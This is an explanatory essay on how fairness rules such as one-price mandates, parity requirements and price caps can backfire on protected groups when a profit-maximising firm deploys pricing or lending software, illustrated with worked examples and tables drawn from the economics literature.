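# Can fairness rules on a profit-maximising AI deployer harm the people they are meant to protect? What the economics of price discrimination and regulated monopoly implies for AI audits

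## What do fairness rules ask of a profit-seeking AI deployer, and what would it mean for one to backfire?

Fairness rules for artificial intelligence are laws, regulations and technical standards that require firms to treat groups of people equally, by some stated measure, when software helps decide what those people pay, whether they get a loan or a job, or how a doctor diagnoses them. The deployer is the firm that uses the software for these decisions, whether or not it built the software. Most deployers are businesses, which obey a new rule but keep seeking profit by adjusting whatever the rule leaves open. Economists have studied such adjustments since at least the 1920s, mainly through the case of a monopolist, a seller without competitors, who charges different groups different prices. Regulators can draw on this work when they consider whether a fairness rule can leave the people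 it is meant to protect worse off than no rule at all.

Suppose a delivery company sells a monthly subscription in two districts of a city, and its pricing software charges $60 in the richer district and $40 in the poorer one. The city council worries that pricing by neighbourhood will hurt poorer households, so it orders the company to charge one price everywhere. The company picks $50. The poorer households the council wanted to protect now pay $10 more, even though the company followed the rule and meant them no harm.

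### How a monopolist sets its prices

In third-degree price discrimination, a seller charges different prices to identifiable groups, but the same price to everyone within a group. *Fair Price Discrimination* (2023) defines this along with two other kinds. In first-degree discrimination, the seller charges each buyer exactly what the product is worth to that buyer. In second-degree discrimination, it sells slightly different versions of the product at different prices.

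The $60 and $40 prices come from the two districts' demand curves, which give the number of buyers at each price. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, 110 − p households subscribe in the richer district and 70 − p in the poorer one, and that each subscription costs the company $10 to supply. At $40, the poorer district has 30 subscribers who each bring in $30 of profit, for a total of $900. Raising or lowering the price by a dollar would reduce the profit to $899. When a demand curve is a straight line, the most profitable price is halfway between the cost of supplying one subscription and the price at which demand falls to zero, which are $10 and $70 here.

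Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026), in *Learning Fair Demand Models*, use the same formula to model data-driven pricing. If demand at price p is a + bp, with b negative, and c is the unit cost, the profit-maximising price is −a/(2b) + c/2. In their model, software first estimates b for each group from past prices and sales, then an optimisation step turns each estimate into a price. Machine learning changes how well the firm knows its demand curves, but the firm still uses the textbook method to set prices from them.

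The poorer district gets the lower price because its households react more strongly to price. Suppose the company charges $50 in both districts and considers adding a dollar. It would lose one household in each district, along with the $40 margin on that household. In the richer district, 59 households would remain to pay the extra dollar, so the company would gain $19 overall. In the poorer district, only 19 would remain, so the company would lose $21. It therefore raises the price in the richer district to $60 and cuts the price in the poorer district to $40.

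If the company must choose a single price, that price will fall between the two separate prices. Cowan (2013) explains in *Welfare-increasing third-degree price discrimination* that a single price above both could not maximise profit, because cutting it would raise profit in both markets. A one-price rule therefore raises the price for the more price-sensitive group, which had been paying less.

Money that changes hands is only part of what buyers gain or lose. On a graph with price on the vertical axis and the number of subscribers on the horizontal axis, the poorer district's demand is a straight line from $70 down to 70 households. A horizontal line at the $40 price meets it at 30 households, and a second horizontal line marks the $10 cost. The triangle above the price line and under the demand line is consumer surplus, the total of what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what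 they pay. Its area is ½ × 30 × 30, or $450. The rectangle below it, between price and cost, is the company's $900 profit. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus profit. The triangle to the right of the rectangle is surplus that neither buyers nor the company receive, because the households it represents value the subscription at more than its $10 cost but less than $40, and so go without.

| | Separate prices | One price |
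|---|---|---|
| Price, poorer district | $40 | $50 |
| Price, richer district | $60 | $50 |
| Subscribers, poorer district | 30 | 20 |
| Subscribers, richer district | 50 | 60 |
| Consumer surplus, poorer district | $450 | $200 |
| Consumer surplus, richer district | $1,250 | $1,800 |
| Profit | $3,400 | $3,200 |
| Total welfare | $5,100 | $5,200 |

Under the rule, ten of the thirty poorer subscribers cancel and the other twenty pay more, yet consumer surplus across the whole city rises by $300 and total welfare by $100. As Cowan recounts, Arthur Pigou proved in 1920 that if demand curves are straight lines and both groups still buy at the single price, the firm sells the same total quantity either way (80 subscriptions here), and a single price allocates that quantity better, so total welfare rises. Other shapes of demand curve can reverse the result. Even where it holds, total welfare is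 a poor guide to how the poorer district fares, because the richer district's gain outweighs its loss.

### What fairness rules equalise

The council's rule equalised prices. Other rules fix other quantities, and the deployer's room for manoeuvre depends on which.

Input rules restrict which facts about a person a model may use. US federal credit law has mostly taken this form since April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote Regulation B, its rule against discrimination in lending. The new official text, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, allows lenders to use neutral criteria unless they intend them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic. State bans on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set a customer's price, also restrict inputs. Maryland's was the first to become law, according to the law firm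 Skadden (2026). An input rule does not guarantee any particular result, because the model can still use related facts that the rule doesn't exclude.

A price rule is simpler to check. Elmachtoub and colleagues note that New York has banned the "pink tax" since 2020. Sellers there may not charge men and women different prices for similar products, but they still choose the common price.

When the decision is a yes or a no, a regulator can look at approval rates instead. The strict version, which computer scientists call demographic parity, requires the deployer to approve the same share of each group: E[c | A=0] = E[c | A=1], where c is the probability that the model approves an applicant and A is the applicant's group. Disparate-impact liability is a looser legal standard. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a neutral policy can be challenged if it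 disproportionately affects a protected class, unless it meets a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet by less disparate means. The CFPB removed this "effects test" from Regulation B in the same rewrite, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The test still applies to many mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act, and it remains in some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

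Approval rates do not show whether the applicants qualify. Equal opportunity instead requires the deployer to approve qualified people in each group at the same rate: E[c | Y=1, A=0] = E[c | Y=1, A=1], where Y=1 marks a qualified person, such as a borrower who would repay. NIST, the US standards agency, sets a similar rule in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for systems that verify people by face or fingerprint, where the qualified people are genuine applicants. No demographic group may have an error rate more than 25% worse than that of the whole population, so if the system wrongly rejects 0.6% of genuine applicants overall, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of any one group. NIST also requires one fixed matching threshold for everybody, which stops the firm from complying by loosening the test for one group. Because the limit is relative, a firm could in principle meet it by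 making the system worse for everyone else. Meeting a parity rule at the better-treated group's expense, with no gain to the other, is called levelling down. A separate NIST ceiling of one false rejection in a hundred limits how far a firm could take this.

Accuracy rules concern the quality of the prediction or measurement itself. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends testing whether these devices, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, work equally well across skin pigmentation. The draft does not bind manufacturers, but Medical Brief reports that it limits the bias between people with light and dark skin to under 3.5% at low oxygen levels and under 1.5% at higher ones. A 2024 federal health rule on clinical algorithms has a related aim.

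An equal-accuracy rule can help or harm consumers if the deployer has only its existing data to work with. In the model of Elmachtoub and colleagues, the seller's best estimate for each group already has the smallest error that the data permit, so the seller can close an accuracy gap only by making its estimate for the better-predicted group worse. It can treat those customers as more price-sensitive than the data suggest, which lowers their price, or as less price-sensitive, which raises it. Both options satisfy the rule, but they have opposite effects on consumer surplus, and likewise on welfare. If the seller picks between them at random, expected consumer surplus and expected welfare both fall at first as the rule tightens.

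Disclosure rules make deployers publish information about their systems without requiring equal treatment or results across groups. NIST makes identity services publish their test results, including results by demographic group, and New York City's hiring-audit law makes employers publish the rates at which their software selects each group. Disclosure can still change what a regulator should do. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a regulator whose only power besides requiring disclosure is to ban inputs. If firms must hand over their training data and training procedure in full, the regulator does best to let them use any characteristic that helps predict the outcome. A fairness audit, meaning an examination of a system's data, design or outcomes, can be used to enforce any of these rules, and what it protects depends on which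 rule it enforces.

### What counts as backfiring

A fairness rule backfires when it leaves the protected group worse off than it would have been without the rule. The protected group is the group the rule is meant to help, even if, like the poorer district, it already had the better terms. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) defines this harm formally for a bank that approves or refuses loans. A group's welfare, W, is the average benefit its members get from the bank's decisions. A rule harms the group if W is lower under the bank's most profitable policy that complies with the rule than under its most profitable unregulated policy.

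Auditors usually measure the gap between groups instead. In the delivery case, the price gap fell from $20 to zero, a perfect score, but the poorer district lost more than half its consumer surplus. A gap can also shrink while both groups lose. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied a standard type of classifier that must keep the difference between groups below a set limit, and counted how many people in each group received the favourable label. They proved that from any starting limit above zero, some tightening leaves neither group better off, and that in certain cases both groups receive fewer favourable labels. Their classifier minimises prediction error, so the result does not require a profit motive. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) likewise warns that maximising welfare under fairness constraints can harm both groups.

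A small example from Ben-Porat and colleagues shows a profit-seeking bank doing the harm. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 2, so it lends to anyone more than two-thirds likely to repay. Groups A and B are the same size, and each contains three equally common types of applicant. In group A, two types have a 75% chance of repaying and the third has a 25% chance. In group B, one type always repays and the other two never do. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B. Group B looks like the one that needs help by that measure, but it does better among people who would repay, since all of them get loans, compared with six in seven in group A.

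Now the regulator imposes equal opportunity. The bank could comply by lending to group A's riskiest applicants, at an expected loss of 1.25 per loan, or by turning away one in seven of group B's good borrowers. It turns them away because that costs less. Group B's approval rate drops from 33% to 29%, and nobody in group A gains a loan.

The example works because the regulator's measure of benefit picks out the wrong group as disadvantaged. Ben-Porat and colleagues study rules that equalise this measure across groups. They prove that, in their model, such a rule cannot lower the welfare of the group that actually has the worse deal if the measure identifies that group correctly, and cannot raise it otherwise. The first half of this result is not obvious, because a bank that lends to nobody also treats both groups equally. The bank never finds that worthwhile under this type of rule, but Ben-Porat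 and colleagues show that it can happen when a regulator forbids the bank to use group membership at all.

A group's average can hide differences among its members. In the loan example, the whole loss falls on one good borrower in seven, and the rest of group B lose nothing. In the delivery case, losses range from $10 for the household that valued the subscription most to almost nothing for one that valued it at barely $40. A rule can also help a group on average and hurt some of its members. For example, a lender barred from using an applicant's sex might approve more women in total but refuse some it used to approve, because the new model ranks people differently. Some rules do guarantee something to individuals. Ben-Porat and colleagues find that when the regulator has measured benefit correctly, everyone in the disadvantaged group who would have received a loan without the rule still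 receives one. From here on, "backfire" refers to the protected group's average, and harm to particular members is treated as a separate finding.

### A firm without prejudice

The argument so far assumes that the deployer has no prejudice and maximises profit within the rule. The delivery company charged poorer households less because doing so was profitable, and it stopped when the rule required it to.

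Such a firm can still want something different from what the public wants. Rambachan and colleagues discuss an algorithm that US health providers used to pick out the sickest patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs instead of their health, and large racial disparities followed. Cost may have been a convenient but poor proxy for health. Rambachan and colleagues also suggest that it may have been the correct target for profit-maximising hospitals and insurers, though not for society. If so, better engineering would not help, because the model already predicts what the firm wants it to predict.

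Prejudice would change the analysis. A lender that dislikes a group turns away some customers who would have been profitable, so a rule that forces it to approve them could help the group and raise the lender's profit. The usual defence of leaving prejudice out is Gary Becker's 1957 argument that unprejudiced employers can hire the workers whom others undervalue, expand, and drive prejudiced employers out of business. That defence relies on competition, so it is weaker for a monopolist. Rambachan and colleagues also accept that some firms may wish to discriminate.

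An unprejudiced deployer may also train its model on other people's prejudiced decisions, and the effect is harder to predict than "bias in, bias out" suggests. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of judges who hold Black defendants to a stricter standard for pretrial release. The Black defendants they release are then safer on average than the white defendants they release, so a model trained on the released defendants' records will rate Black defendants more favourably than the judges did.

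## When does requiring one price for everyone hurt the group it was meant to help?

As the delivery example showed, a one-price rule normally backfires when regulators intend it to help the group that was paying less. It can also fail both groups, because the seller may stop serving the lower-paying group or raise the price for everyone. These results apply to a single seller whose cost of supplying a customer is the same in both groups.

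The low-price group is the one that pays less when the seller may set separate prices, and the high-price group is the one that pays more. Economists call them the weak and strong markets, terms from Joan Robinson's 1933 book.

### Who gains and who loses

Suppose a seller has no production costs, and at price p, 10 − p people buy in one group and 6 − p in the other. If the seller can set separate prices, it charges the first group 5, which maximises p(10 − p), and the second group 3, which maximises p(6 − p). It sells 5 units to the high-price group and 3 to the low-price group. If it must charge everyone the same price, total demand is 16 − 2p and revenue is highest at a price of 4. It then sells 6 units to the high-price group and 2 to the low-price group, so total sales remain 8.

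The low-price group's consumer surplus falls from 4.5 to 2, while the high-price group's rises from 12.5 to 18. Profit falls from 34 to 32, but total welfare rises from 51 to 52. The rule works if the regulator wanted to help the high-price group, but not if it wanted to help the low-price group, which loses more than half its surplus.

A protected group may be the one paying the higher price or the one paying the lower price. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, cite research finding that Black borrowers paid higher interest on car loans and that a test-preparation company charged Asian Americans more. They suggest several reasons why a group might accept a higher price: its members may find it harder to shop around, know less about what competitors charge, or live where few lenders operate. None of these requires the group to be rich. New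 York's ban on the pink tax is also meant to help the higher-paying group, if women were paying more. A regulator can't tell whether a one-price rule will help a disadvantaged group just from knowing that it pays a different price from another group.

The size of the effect depends on how different the groups are. Suppose demand is a − p in one group and b − p in the other, with a larger than b. The separate prices are a/2 and b/2, and the single price is (a + b)/4. The single-price rule therefore raises the low-price group's price by (a − b)/4 and total welfare by (a − b)²/16. As the difference between the groups grows, the rule harms the low-price group more while raising total welfare more, until the seller stops selling to that group.

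### When the total rises and when it falls

Most economists who studied one-price rules asked how they affect total welfare, and their results show whether the low-price group's loss at least benefits everyone else. The central finding is that separate prices can raise total welfare only if they raise total output. Aguirre, Cowan and Vickers (2009), in *Monopoly Price Discrimination and Demand Curvature*, trace this finding from Pigou's 1920 case of straight-line demand through Robinson's work on the shape of demand. Schmalensee (1980), in *Output and welfare implications of monopolistic third-degree price discrimination*, developed Robinson's analysis, and Hal Varian proved the output condition in very general form in 1985.

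Suppose the seller in the example moves from a single price of 4 to separate prices of 5 and 3. The sales it gains in the low-price group go to people who value the good at between 3 and 4, while the sales it loses in the high-price group had gone to people who valued it at between 4 and 5. A sale gained is therefore worth at most 4 and a sale lost at least 4, so welfare can rise only if the seller gains more sales than it loses. Here it gains one and loses one, so welfare does not rise.

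Cowan, in the 2013 paper, writes this as a pair of bounds. If p is the single price, c the unit cost, p₁ and p₂ the separate prices, and Δq₁ and Δq₂ the changes in sales when the seller switches to them, the change in total welfare ΔW satisfies

(p − c)(Δq₁ + Δq₂) > ΔW > (p₁ − c)Δq₁ + (p₂ − c)Δq₂.

In the example, the upper bound is 0, the lower bound is −2, and the true change is −1. Applied in reverse, the result means that a one-price rule that does not reduce total sales must raise total welfare. This is a useful check for a regulator because sales are much easier to observe than surplus. But it does not show how the protected group fares. In the example, sales stayed at 8 while the low-price group lost 2.5.

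Whether separate prices raise or lower total output depends on how the two groups' demand curves bend. Demand is convex if each further price cut brings in more new buyers than the last, and concave if each further price rise drives away more buyers than the last. If the low-price group's demand is convex, a seller free to set separate prices will cut that group's price deeply and win many customers. If the high-price group's demand is concave, the seller will raise that group's price only a little and lose few. Total output then rises, and a one-price rule would lower it. Robinson conjectured that the high-price group's demand had to be "in some sense" the more concave of the two, and *Joan Robinson Was Almost Right* later made that condition precise.

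Aguirre and colleagues turn this into conditions on total welfare. They assume that both groups keep buying at the single price, and they add a technical condition that most standard demand curves meet. A one-price rule raises total welfare if, at the single price, demand in the high-price group is at least as convex as in the low-price group. Two straight lines pass this test, because neither bends. The opposite result needs a measure of curvature, σ = −q·p″(q)/p′(q), where p(q) is the price at which q units sell. Using w for the low-price group and s for the high-price group, a one-price rule lowers total welfare if

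(p_w − c)/(2 − σ_w) ≥ (p_s − c)/(2 − σ_s)

at the separate prices. Since p_w is below p_s, this requires the low-price group's curve to bend more and the two prices to be fairly close. In many remaining cases, some price difference is better than none but the seller, left alone, goes too far.

Separate prices can hurt consumers even when they raise total welfare, because total welfare includes profit. Cowan (2009), in *Third-Degree Price Discrimination and Consumer Surplus*, gives thresholds for the case where both groups' demand curves have the same constant curvature, σ (0 for a straight line), and the separate prices are close together. Separate prices then raise total output if σ is above 0, total welfare if it is above 1, and consumer surplus only if it is above 1.5.

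A monopolist facing demand with curvature σ passes on a share 1/(2 − σ) of any small cost increase. With straight-line demand, it passes on half. At a curvature of 1 it passes on the whole increase, and at 1.5 it passes on twice the increase. Aguirre and colleagues point out that a regression of price on cost can estimate this share without estimating demand. Under Cowan's assumptions, if a firm passes on less than the full increase, a one-price rule would raise both overall consumer surplus and total welfare. The rule reduces overall consumer surplus only if the firm passes on more than twice the increase, which would be unusual.

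The assumption of constant curvature matters, though. Analysts often model yes-or-no purchases with an S-shaped logistic curve, which is convex at high prices and concave at low ones. In the 2013 paper Cowan proved that if people's valuations in each group follow logistic distributions that differ only in their averages, separate prices always raise total welfare, regardless of the number of groups or their relative sizes. An economist who fits straight lines to a firm's sales may therefore conclude that a one-price rule raises total welfare, while another who fits logistic curves to the same sales concludes that the rule lowers it. The low-price group loses under the rule in both models.

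In *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) derive the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus that could result when a monopolist splits its market, without choosing a demand curve. They use only prices and quantities from before and after the split, and assume that demand did not change and that the seller always chose its most profitable prices.

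In the example's records, 8 units sold at a price of 4, then 3 units sold at 3 and 5 units at 5. The low-price group saved at most 1 on each of its 3 units, and the high-price group lost at least 1 on each of its 5, so consumers together lost at least 2. Thereze and Vaidya's worst-case formula gives a maximum loss of 3.8, and the true loss is 3. A regulator could run the same comparison before and after a one-price rule. If it also had each group's purchases, it could calculate the effect on the protected group alone. The low-price group bought 3 units at a price of 3 and 2 units at a price of 4, so the rule cost it between 2 and 3.

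### When the seller drops the low-price group

Suppose the low-price group is poorer, so that 3 − p of its members buy at price p instead of 6 − p. With separate prices, the high-price group still pays 5 and the low-price group pays 1.5. Under a one-price rule, the seller can keep the low-price group only by charging everyone less than 3, which would bring in less than 21. The seller instead charges 5 and sells only to the high-price group, because that earns 25.

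This is exclusion, in which the seller stops serving a group because serving it on the required terms costs more than it earns. The low-price group loses its entire surplus of 1.125, and the seller loses the 2.25 of profit it made from that group. The high-price group still pays 5 and gains nothing. Total welfare falls from 40.9 to 37.5.

Varian (1987) calls this kind of example "quite robust" in *Price Discrimination*, a survey of the field. Hausman and MacKie-Mason (1988) proved a general version in *Price Discrimination and Patent Policy*. If there are two groups, a single price would shut one of them out, and the cost of an extra unit is constant or falling, then allowing separate prices makes nobody worse off. So a one-price rule that shuts out one group in such a market helps neither. Hausman and MacKie-Mason had in mind new inventions such as Kevlar, a fibre that Du Pont sold at different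 prices for tyre belts, undersea cables and other uses. Buyers who have good substitutes for a new material will pay only a low price for it, so a single price may shut them out.

Cohen and colleagues show that with more than two groups, total welfare can end up higher or lower after the firm excludes one, because the groups it still serves may pay less than before. The excluded group loses all its surplus from the product in either case.

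A seller that must charge everyone the same price will drop the low-price group if the groups differ enough in what they would pay. Suppose the seller has no costs and the groups' demands at price p are a − p and b − p, where a and b are the most anyone in the high-price and low-price groups would pay. The seller earns (a + b)²/8 by serving both groups and a²/4 by serving only the high-price group, so it drops the low-price group if b is less than about 41% of a. If a is 10, for example, the threshold for b is about 4.14. The threshold also depends on the sizes of the groups. A seller with more high-price customers loses more by cutting their price, so a smaller gap between the groups is enough for it to drop the low-price group.

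A simpler test avoids estimating these numbers. Aguirre and colleagues note that if some members of the low-price group would still buy at the price the high-price group pays now, the seller will keep serving both groups at a single price. Suppose the high-price group's demand is 10 − p and it pays 5. If the low-price group's demand is 6 − p, one person in it would buy at 5, but if its demand is 3 − p, nobody would. Passing the test means the seller will keep some of the low-price group as customers, though many of its members may still stop buying.

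A closely related condition matters for rules that restrict data instead of prices. A regulator who bans some of a firm's customer data usually does not know what else the firm knows. Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025) therefore ask in *Good Data and Bad Data* when extra information always lowers welfare, whatever the seller already knows. If each group's demand is θ − p, where p is the price and θ is the highest price anyone in the group would pay, extra information always lowers welfare as long as no group's θ is more than twice another's. This condition holds for θ values of 10 and 6 but not for 10 and 3.

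When the groups pass the test, every restriction on the data raises both total welfare and consumer surplus, even if the firm can still charge different prices. When they fail, the regulator can't be sure whether a restriction will help or harm, because one more piece of data might let the firm offer the poorer group a price it can afford.

### Limiting the price gap instead of closing it

A regulator may allow prices to differ, but only up to a limit. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has discussed limiting the difference between what new and longstanding customers pay. Vickers (2020), in *Direct Welfare Analysis of Relative Price Regulation*, treats a ban on price discrimination as a special case of such limits, where the permitted difference is zero.

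In the exclusion example, the price gap without regulation is 3.5. If the regulator allows a gap of r and the seller serves both groups, it charges (13 + 2r)/4 to the high-price group and (13 − 2r)/4 to the low-price group, and its profit is 21.125 + 3.5r − 0.5r². The seller can always earn 25 by serving only the high-price group, so it serves both only if r is at least about 1.38.

| Permitted gap | High-price group pays | Low-price group pays | Low-price group's surplus | High-price group's surplus | Total welfare |
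|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.00 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 12.5 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 1.4 | 3.95 | 2.55 | 0.10 | 18.3 | 43.4 |
| 1 | 5.00 | Excluded | 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

A moderate limit on the price gap produces more total welfare than either a ban on price differences or no rule, but any limit that binds leaves the low-price group with less surplus than it would have without one. Even with a limit of 2 on the price gap, that group loses three-quarters of its surplus, although the high-price group gains much more than the low-price group loses.

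The table also shows that total welfare is highest just before the seller drops the low-price group and lowest just after, which leaves little room for error. Cohen and colleagues prove that this always holds with two groups and straight-line demand, provided exclusion occurs. In one of their examples, where about two-thirds of the population belongs to the high-price group, the regulator can close only about a fifth of the gap before the firm stops selling to the low-price group. They also find that the first small step does the most good for the least lost profit, which is a reason for a cautious regulator to stop early.

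When demand is linear and both groups still buy, Pigou found that separate prices lower total welfare, and Aguirre and colleagues showed that total welfare rises steadily as the permitted price gap narrows. Cohen and colleagues describe the benefit of a mild limit as surprising because they read the older literature as finding that separate prices raise total welfare. Their contribution is to identify the point at which pricing out one group interrupts the improvement.

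### When everybody's price rises

In all these examples, the single price lies between the separate prices or equals the higher one. Cowan argued, as described earlier, that it can never exceed both, assuming that profit from each group rises to a single peak as the price increases and then falls. Nahata, Ostaszewski and Sahoo (1990), in *Direction of Price Changes in Third-Degree Price Discrimination*, proved this result under that assumption and showed that without it, replacing a single price with separate prices can raise every group's price or lower every group's price.

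Suppose each group has 100 people. In group one, 39 people value the good at 10 and 61 value it at 4. In group two, 58 value it at 10 and 42 value it at 6. Production again costs nothing.

In group one, the seller would earn 400 by charging 4 and selling to everyone, or 390 by charging 10 and selling only to the 39 people who will pay that much, so it charges 4. In group two, it would earn 600 at a price of 6 and 580 at a price of 10, so it charges 6. Under a one-price rule, it would earn 800 at a price of 4, 834 at 6 and 970 at 10, so it charges everyone 10.

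Now 103 of the 200 people go without the good, and the other 97 pay exactly what it is worth to them. Profit falls only from 1,000 to 970, but consumer surplus falls from 466 to zero, so whichever group the regulator wanted to protect loses all of its surplus.

In each group, two prices earn the seller nearly the same profit. The higher price is 10 in both groups, but the lower one is 4 in group one and 6 in group two, so a seller that must choose a single price loses the least profit by charging 10. The single price is still 10, and the separate prices are still 4 and 6, if anywhere from 23 to 39 people in group one value the good at 10 and the rest value it at 4. But the example does depend on valuations being clustered, with keen buyers willing to pay far more than casual ones and few people in between. An auditor who sees only a group's average willingness to pay would miss this clustering.

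Economies of scale can produce the same outcome with smooth demand curves. Hausman and MacKie-Mason give the example of a firm that can make each unit for $10, or spend $65 on a better plant and make each unit for $5. With separate prices, it charges one group $21.67 and the other, much more price-sensitive group $6.25. The low price brings in enough sales to pay for the better plant. Under a single price, the firm gives up those sales, keeps the plant with the higher running cost and charges everyone $42.97. The price roughly doubles for one group and rises almost sevenfold for the other. Software often has this cost structure, with a large initial outlay and low running costs.

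Both examples are possible because a one-price rule controls only the difference between prices, whereas a price cap would also restrain their level.

### Equalising something other than price

A regulator could equalise an outcome other than price. Cohen and colleagues consider four measures of fairness between two groups. Price fairness compares the prices the groups are charged, and demand fairness compares the share of each group that buys. Surplus fairness compares average consumer surplus per person, counting non-buyers as zero. No-purchase valuation fairness compares the average value that non-buyers in each group place on the good, on the idea that missing out is a greater harm to people who value the good more.

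The regulator can also require the two groups' scores on the chosen measure, M₀ and M₁, to move closer together without becoming equal. A rule of strength α limits the gap between them to at most (1 − α) times its unregulated size. The rule imposes no constraint at α = 0 and requires equal scores at α = 1.

The four measures give conflicting results for the example at the start, which has 10 potential buyers in the high-price group and 6 in the low-price group. Each cell below lists the high-price group first.

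| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Share of the group that buys | 50% and 50% | 60% and 33% |
| Average surplus per person | 1.25 and 0.75 | 1.80 and 0.33 |
| Average value to non-buyers | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |

When the firm charges each group a separate price, the two groups have exactly equal access to the good. Requiring one price makes access unequal and widens the gap in surplus. The firm would then pass an audit of prices that it would have failed before the rule, but fail an audit of access that it would have passed.

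Cohen and colleagues prove that no prices can equalise all four measures if the groups value the good differently on average. A group's average valuation is the sum of three parts: the share who do not buy times their average valuation, the average surplus, and the price times the share who buy. If all four measures were equal across groups, each part would be equal, and so would the averages. In the example the averages are 5 and 3, so at least one measure must differ. Usually even two measures cannot both be equalised. With straight-line demand of this kind, the only pair that can be equal while both groups buy is price and no-purchase valuation, which are equal in the table. With exponential demand, no pair can be equal at any positive price.

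They then work out what each rule does to total welfare when demand is a straight line:

- Price fairness raises it until the seller drops the low-price group, after which it is lower than with no rule.
- Demand fairness lowers it, and a stricter rule lowers it further.
- Surplus fairness always leaves it lower than with no rule.
- No-purchase valuation fairness always raises it.

These findings mostly hold in Cohen and colleagues' computer tests with other demand curves, although no-purchase valuation fairness no longer always raises welfare. In the logistic example they display, a little price fairness raises total welfare. This is consistent with Cowan's proof that separate prices are better under logistic demand, because the proof requires valuations to be equally spread out in both groups, and in the example they are five times as spread out in the high-price group.

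No-purchase valuation fairness would be the wrong rule for protecting a group on the low-price side, although these results might lead a regulator to choose it over rules about access or surplus. If demand is 10 − p in one group and 3 − p in the other, and the non-buyers' average valuations must be equal, the seller's best response is to charge 3. The high-price group's price falls from 5 to 3 and total welfare rises from 40.9 to 45.5, but nobody in the low-price group buys, since none of them values the good at more than 3.

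The rules that lower total welfare help the low-price group instead. If the seller with demands of 10 − p and 6 − p must equalise average surplus between the groups, it charges the high-price group about 5.42 and the low-price group about 2.45. The low-price group's total surplus rises from 4.5 to 6.3, and total welfare falls from 51 to 50.3. An equal-access rule would also help the poorer district in the delivery example. To sell to the same share of each district's potential subscribers, the company would cut the poorer district's price from $40 to $38.71 and raise the richer district's from $60 to $60.82. The poorer district's consumer surplus would rise from $450 to $490, and total welfare would fall by less than $4.

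## What if the regulator also caps the firm's average price?

A price cap is a regulator's ceiling on a firm's average price. The firm chooses the individual prices beneath it.

Adding a price cap to a one-price rule removes some of the rule's dangers. In the earlier example, the seller charged prices of 4 and 6, averaging 5, before the rule and a single price of 10 after it. If the regulator had also capped the price at 5, the seller would have charged everyone 4, because it would earn 800 at that price and only 695 at 5. Group one would have paid the same as before the rule, and group two would have paid 2 less.

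However, a cap at the old average price does not keep every group in the market. In the exclusion example, with demands of 10 − p and 3 − p, the seller's average price before the rule was about 4.19, but nobody in the low-price group will pay more than 3. The regulator would need to set the cap below 3 to keep that group buying.

### Why utilities have price caps

The UK government took many utilities into state ownership in the late 1940s. Littlechild (2024) recalls that short-term considerations then dominated their prices and capital spending, and that they became increasingly inefficient. When ministers prepared to sell British Telecom (BT), the national telephone company, they had to prevent it from overcharging as a private monopoly. The government promised in a parliamentary debate that BT would have no opportunity to set excessive charges where it had a virtual monopoly (Hansard,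 1983).

According to a World Bank note on the UK's price caps, the first two proposals for regulating BT were a maximum rate of return and a profits levy that would fall as its output rose. The government asked Stephen Littlechild, then a professor at Birmingham, to choose between them. He proposed a price cap instead, and the government adopted it.

The formula is RPI − X, where RPI is retail price inflation and X is a number the regulator sets. If inflation is 5% and X is 3, the firm may raise its average price by up to 2%. Cowan (1995), in *Topics in Price Cap Regulation*, explains that UK regulators fixed the formula for four or five years at a time. A firm that cut its costs during that time kept the savings, so it had a reason to become efficient even if the regulator knew little about its costs.

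These caps usually applied to an average, so the firm could raise some prices if it lowered others. Interest-rate caps typically limit each loan separately, so charging less on one loan does not let a lender exceed the cap on another.

### Two ways to calculate the average

A fixed-weight cap limits a weighted average of the prices that different groups pay. The regulator sets the weights, usually from what each group bought at some starting price, and they stay the same whatever the firm sells afterwards. An average-revenue cap limits the firm's revenue divided by the number of units it sells. Each group's price then counts in proportion to what that group actually buys, which the firm can change by changing its prices.

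A cap on average revenue is easy to understand and works for any product whose units can be added together, such as therms of gas. British Gas received one in 1986, according to the World Bank note, and Cowan also lists the regional electricity companies and several airports. Adding local and long-distance phone calls together makes less sense, so BT's cap weighted the price of each service by that service's share of the previous year's revenue.

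Armstrong and Vickers (1991), in *Welfare Effects of Price Discrimination by a Regulated Monopolist*, asked whether a firm under a price cap should be free to charge different groups different prices. They found that consumers as a whole gain from this freedom if the cap uses fixed weights based on demand at a uniform price, and lose if the cap limits average revenue.

Suppose the regulator sets a cap of 3 for the earlier seller, which has no costs and faces demands of 10 − p and 6 − p. If the seller must also charge both groups the same price, it charges 3 and sells 7 units to the high-price group and 3 to the low-price group. The fixed-weight cap uses those quantities as weights, so 7 times the high-price group's price plus 3 times the low-price group's price cannot exceed 30.

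| | One price | Separate prices, fixed-weight cap | Separate prices, average-revenue cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-price group pays | 3.00 | 3.31 | 3.81 |
| Low-price group pays | 3.00 | 2.28 | 1.81 |
| Units sold to high-price group | 7.00 | 6.69 | 6.19 |
| Units sold to low-price group | 3.00 | 3.72 | 4.19 |
| High-price group's surplus | 24.50 | 22.38 | 19.17 |
| Low-price group's surplus | 4.50 | 6.93 | 8.79 |
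| All consumers' surplus | 29.00 | 29.31 | 27.96 |
| Profit | 30.00 | 30.62 | 31.16 |
| Total welfare | 59.00 | 59.93 | 59.12 |

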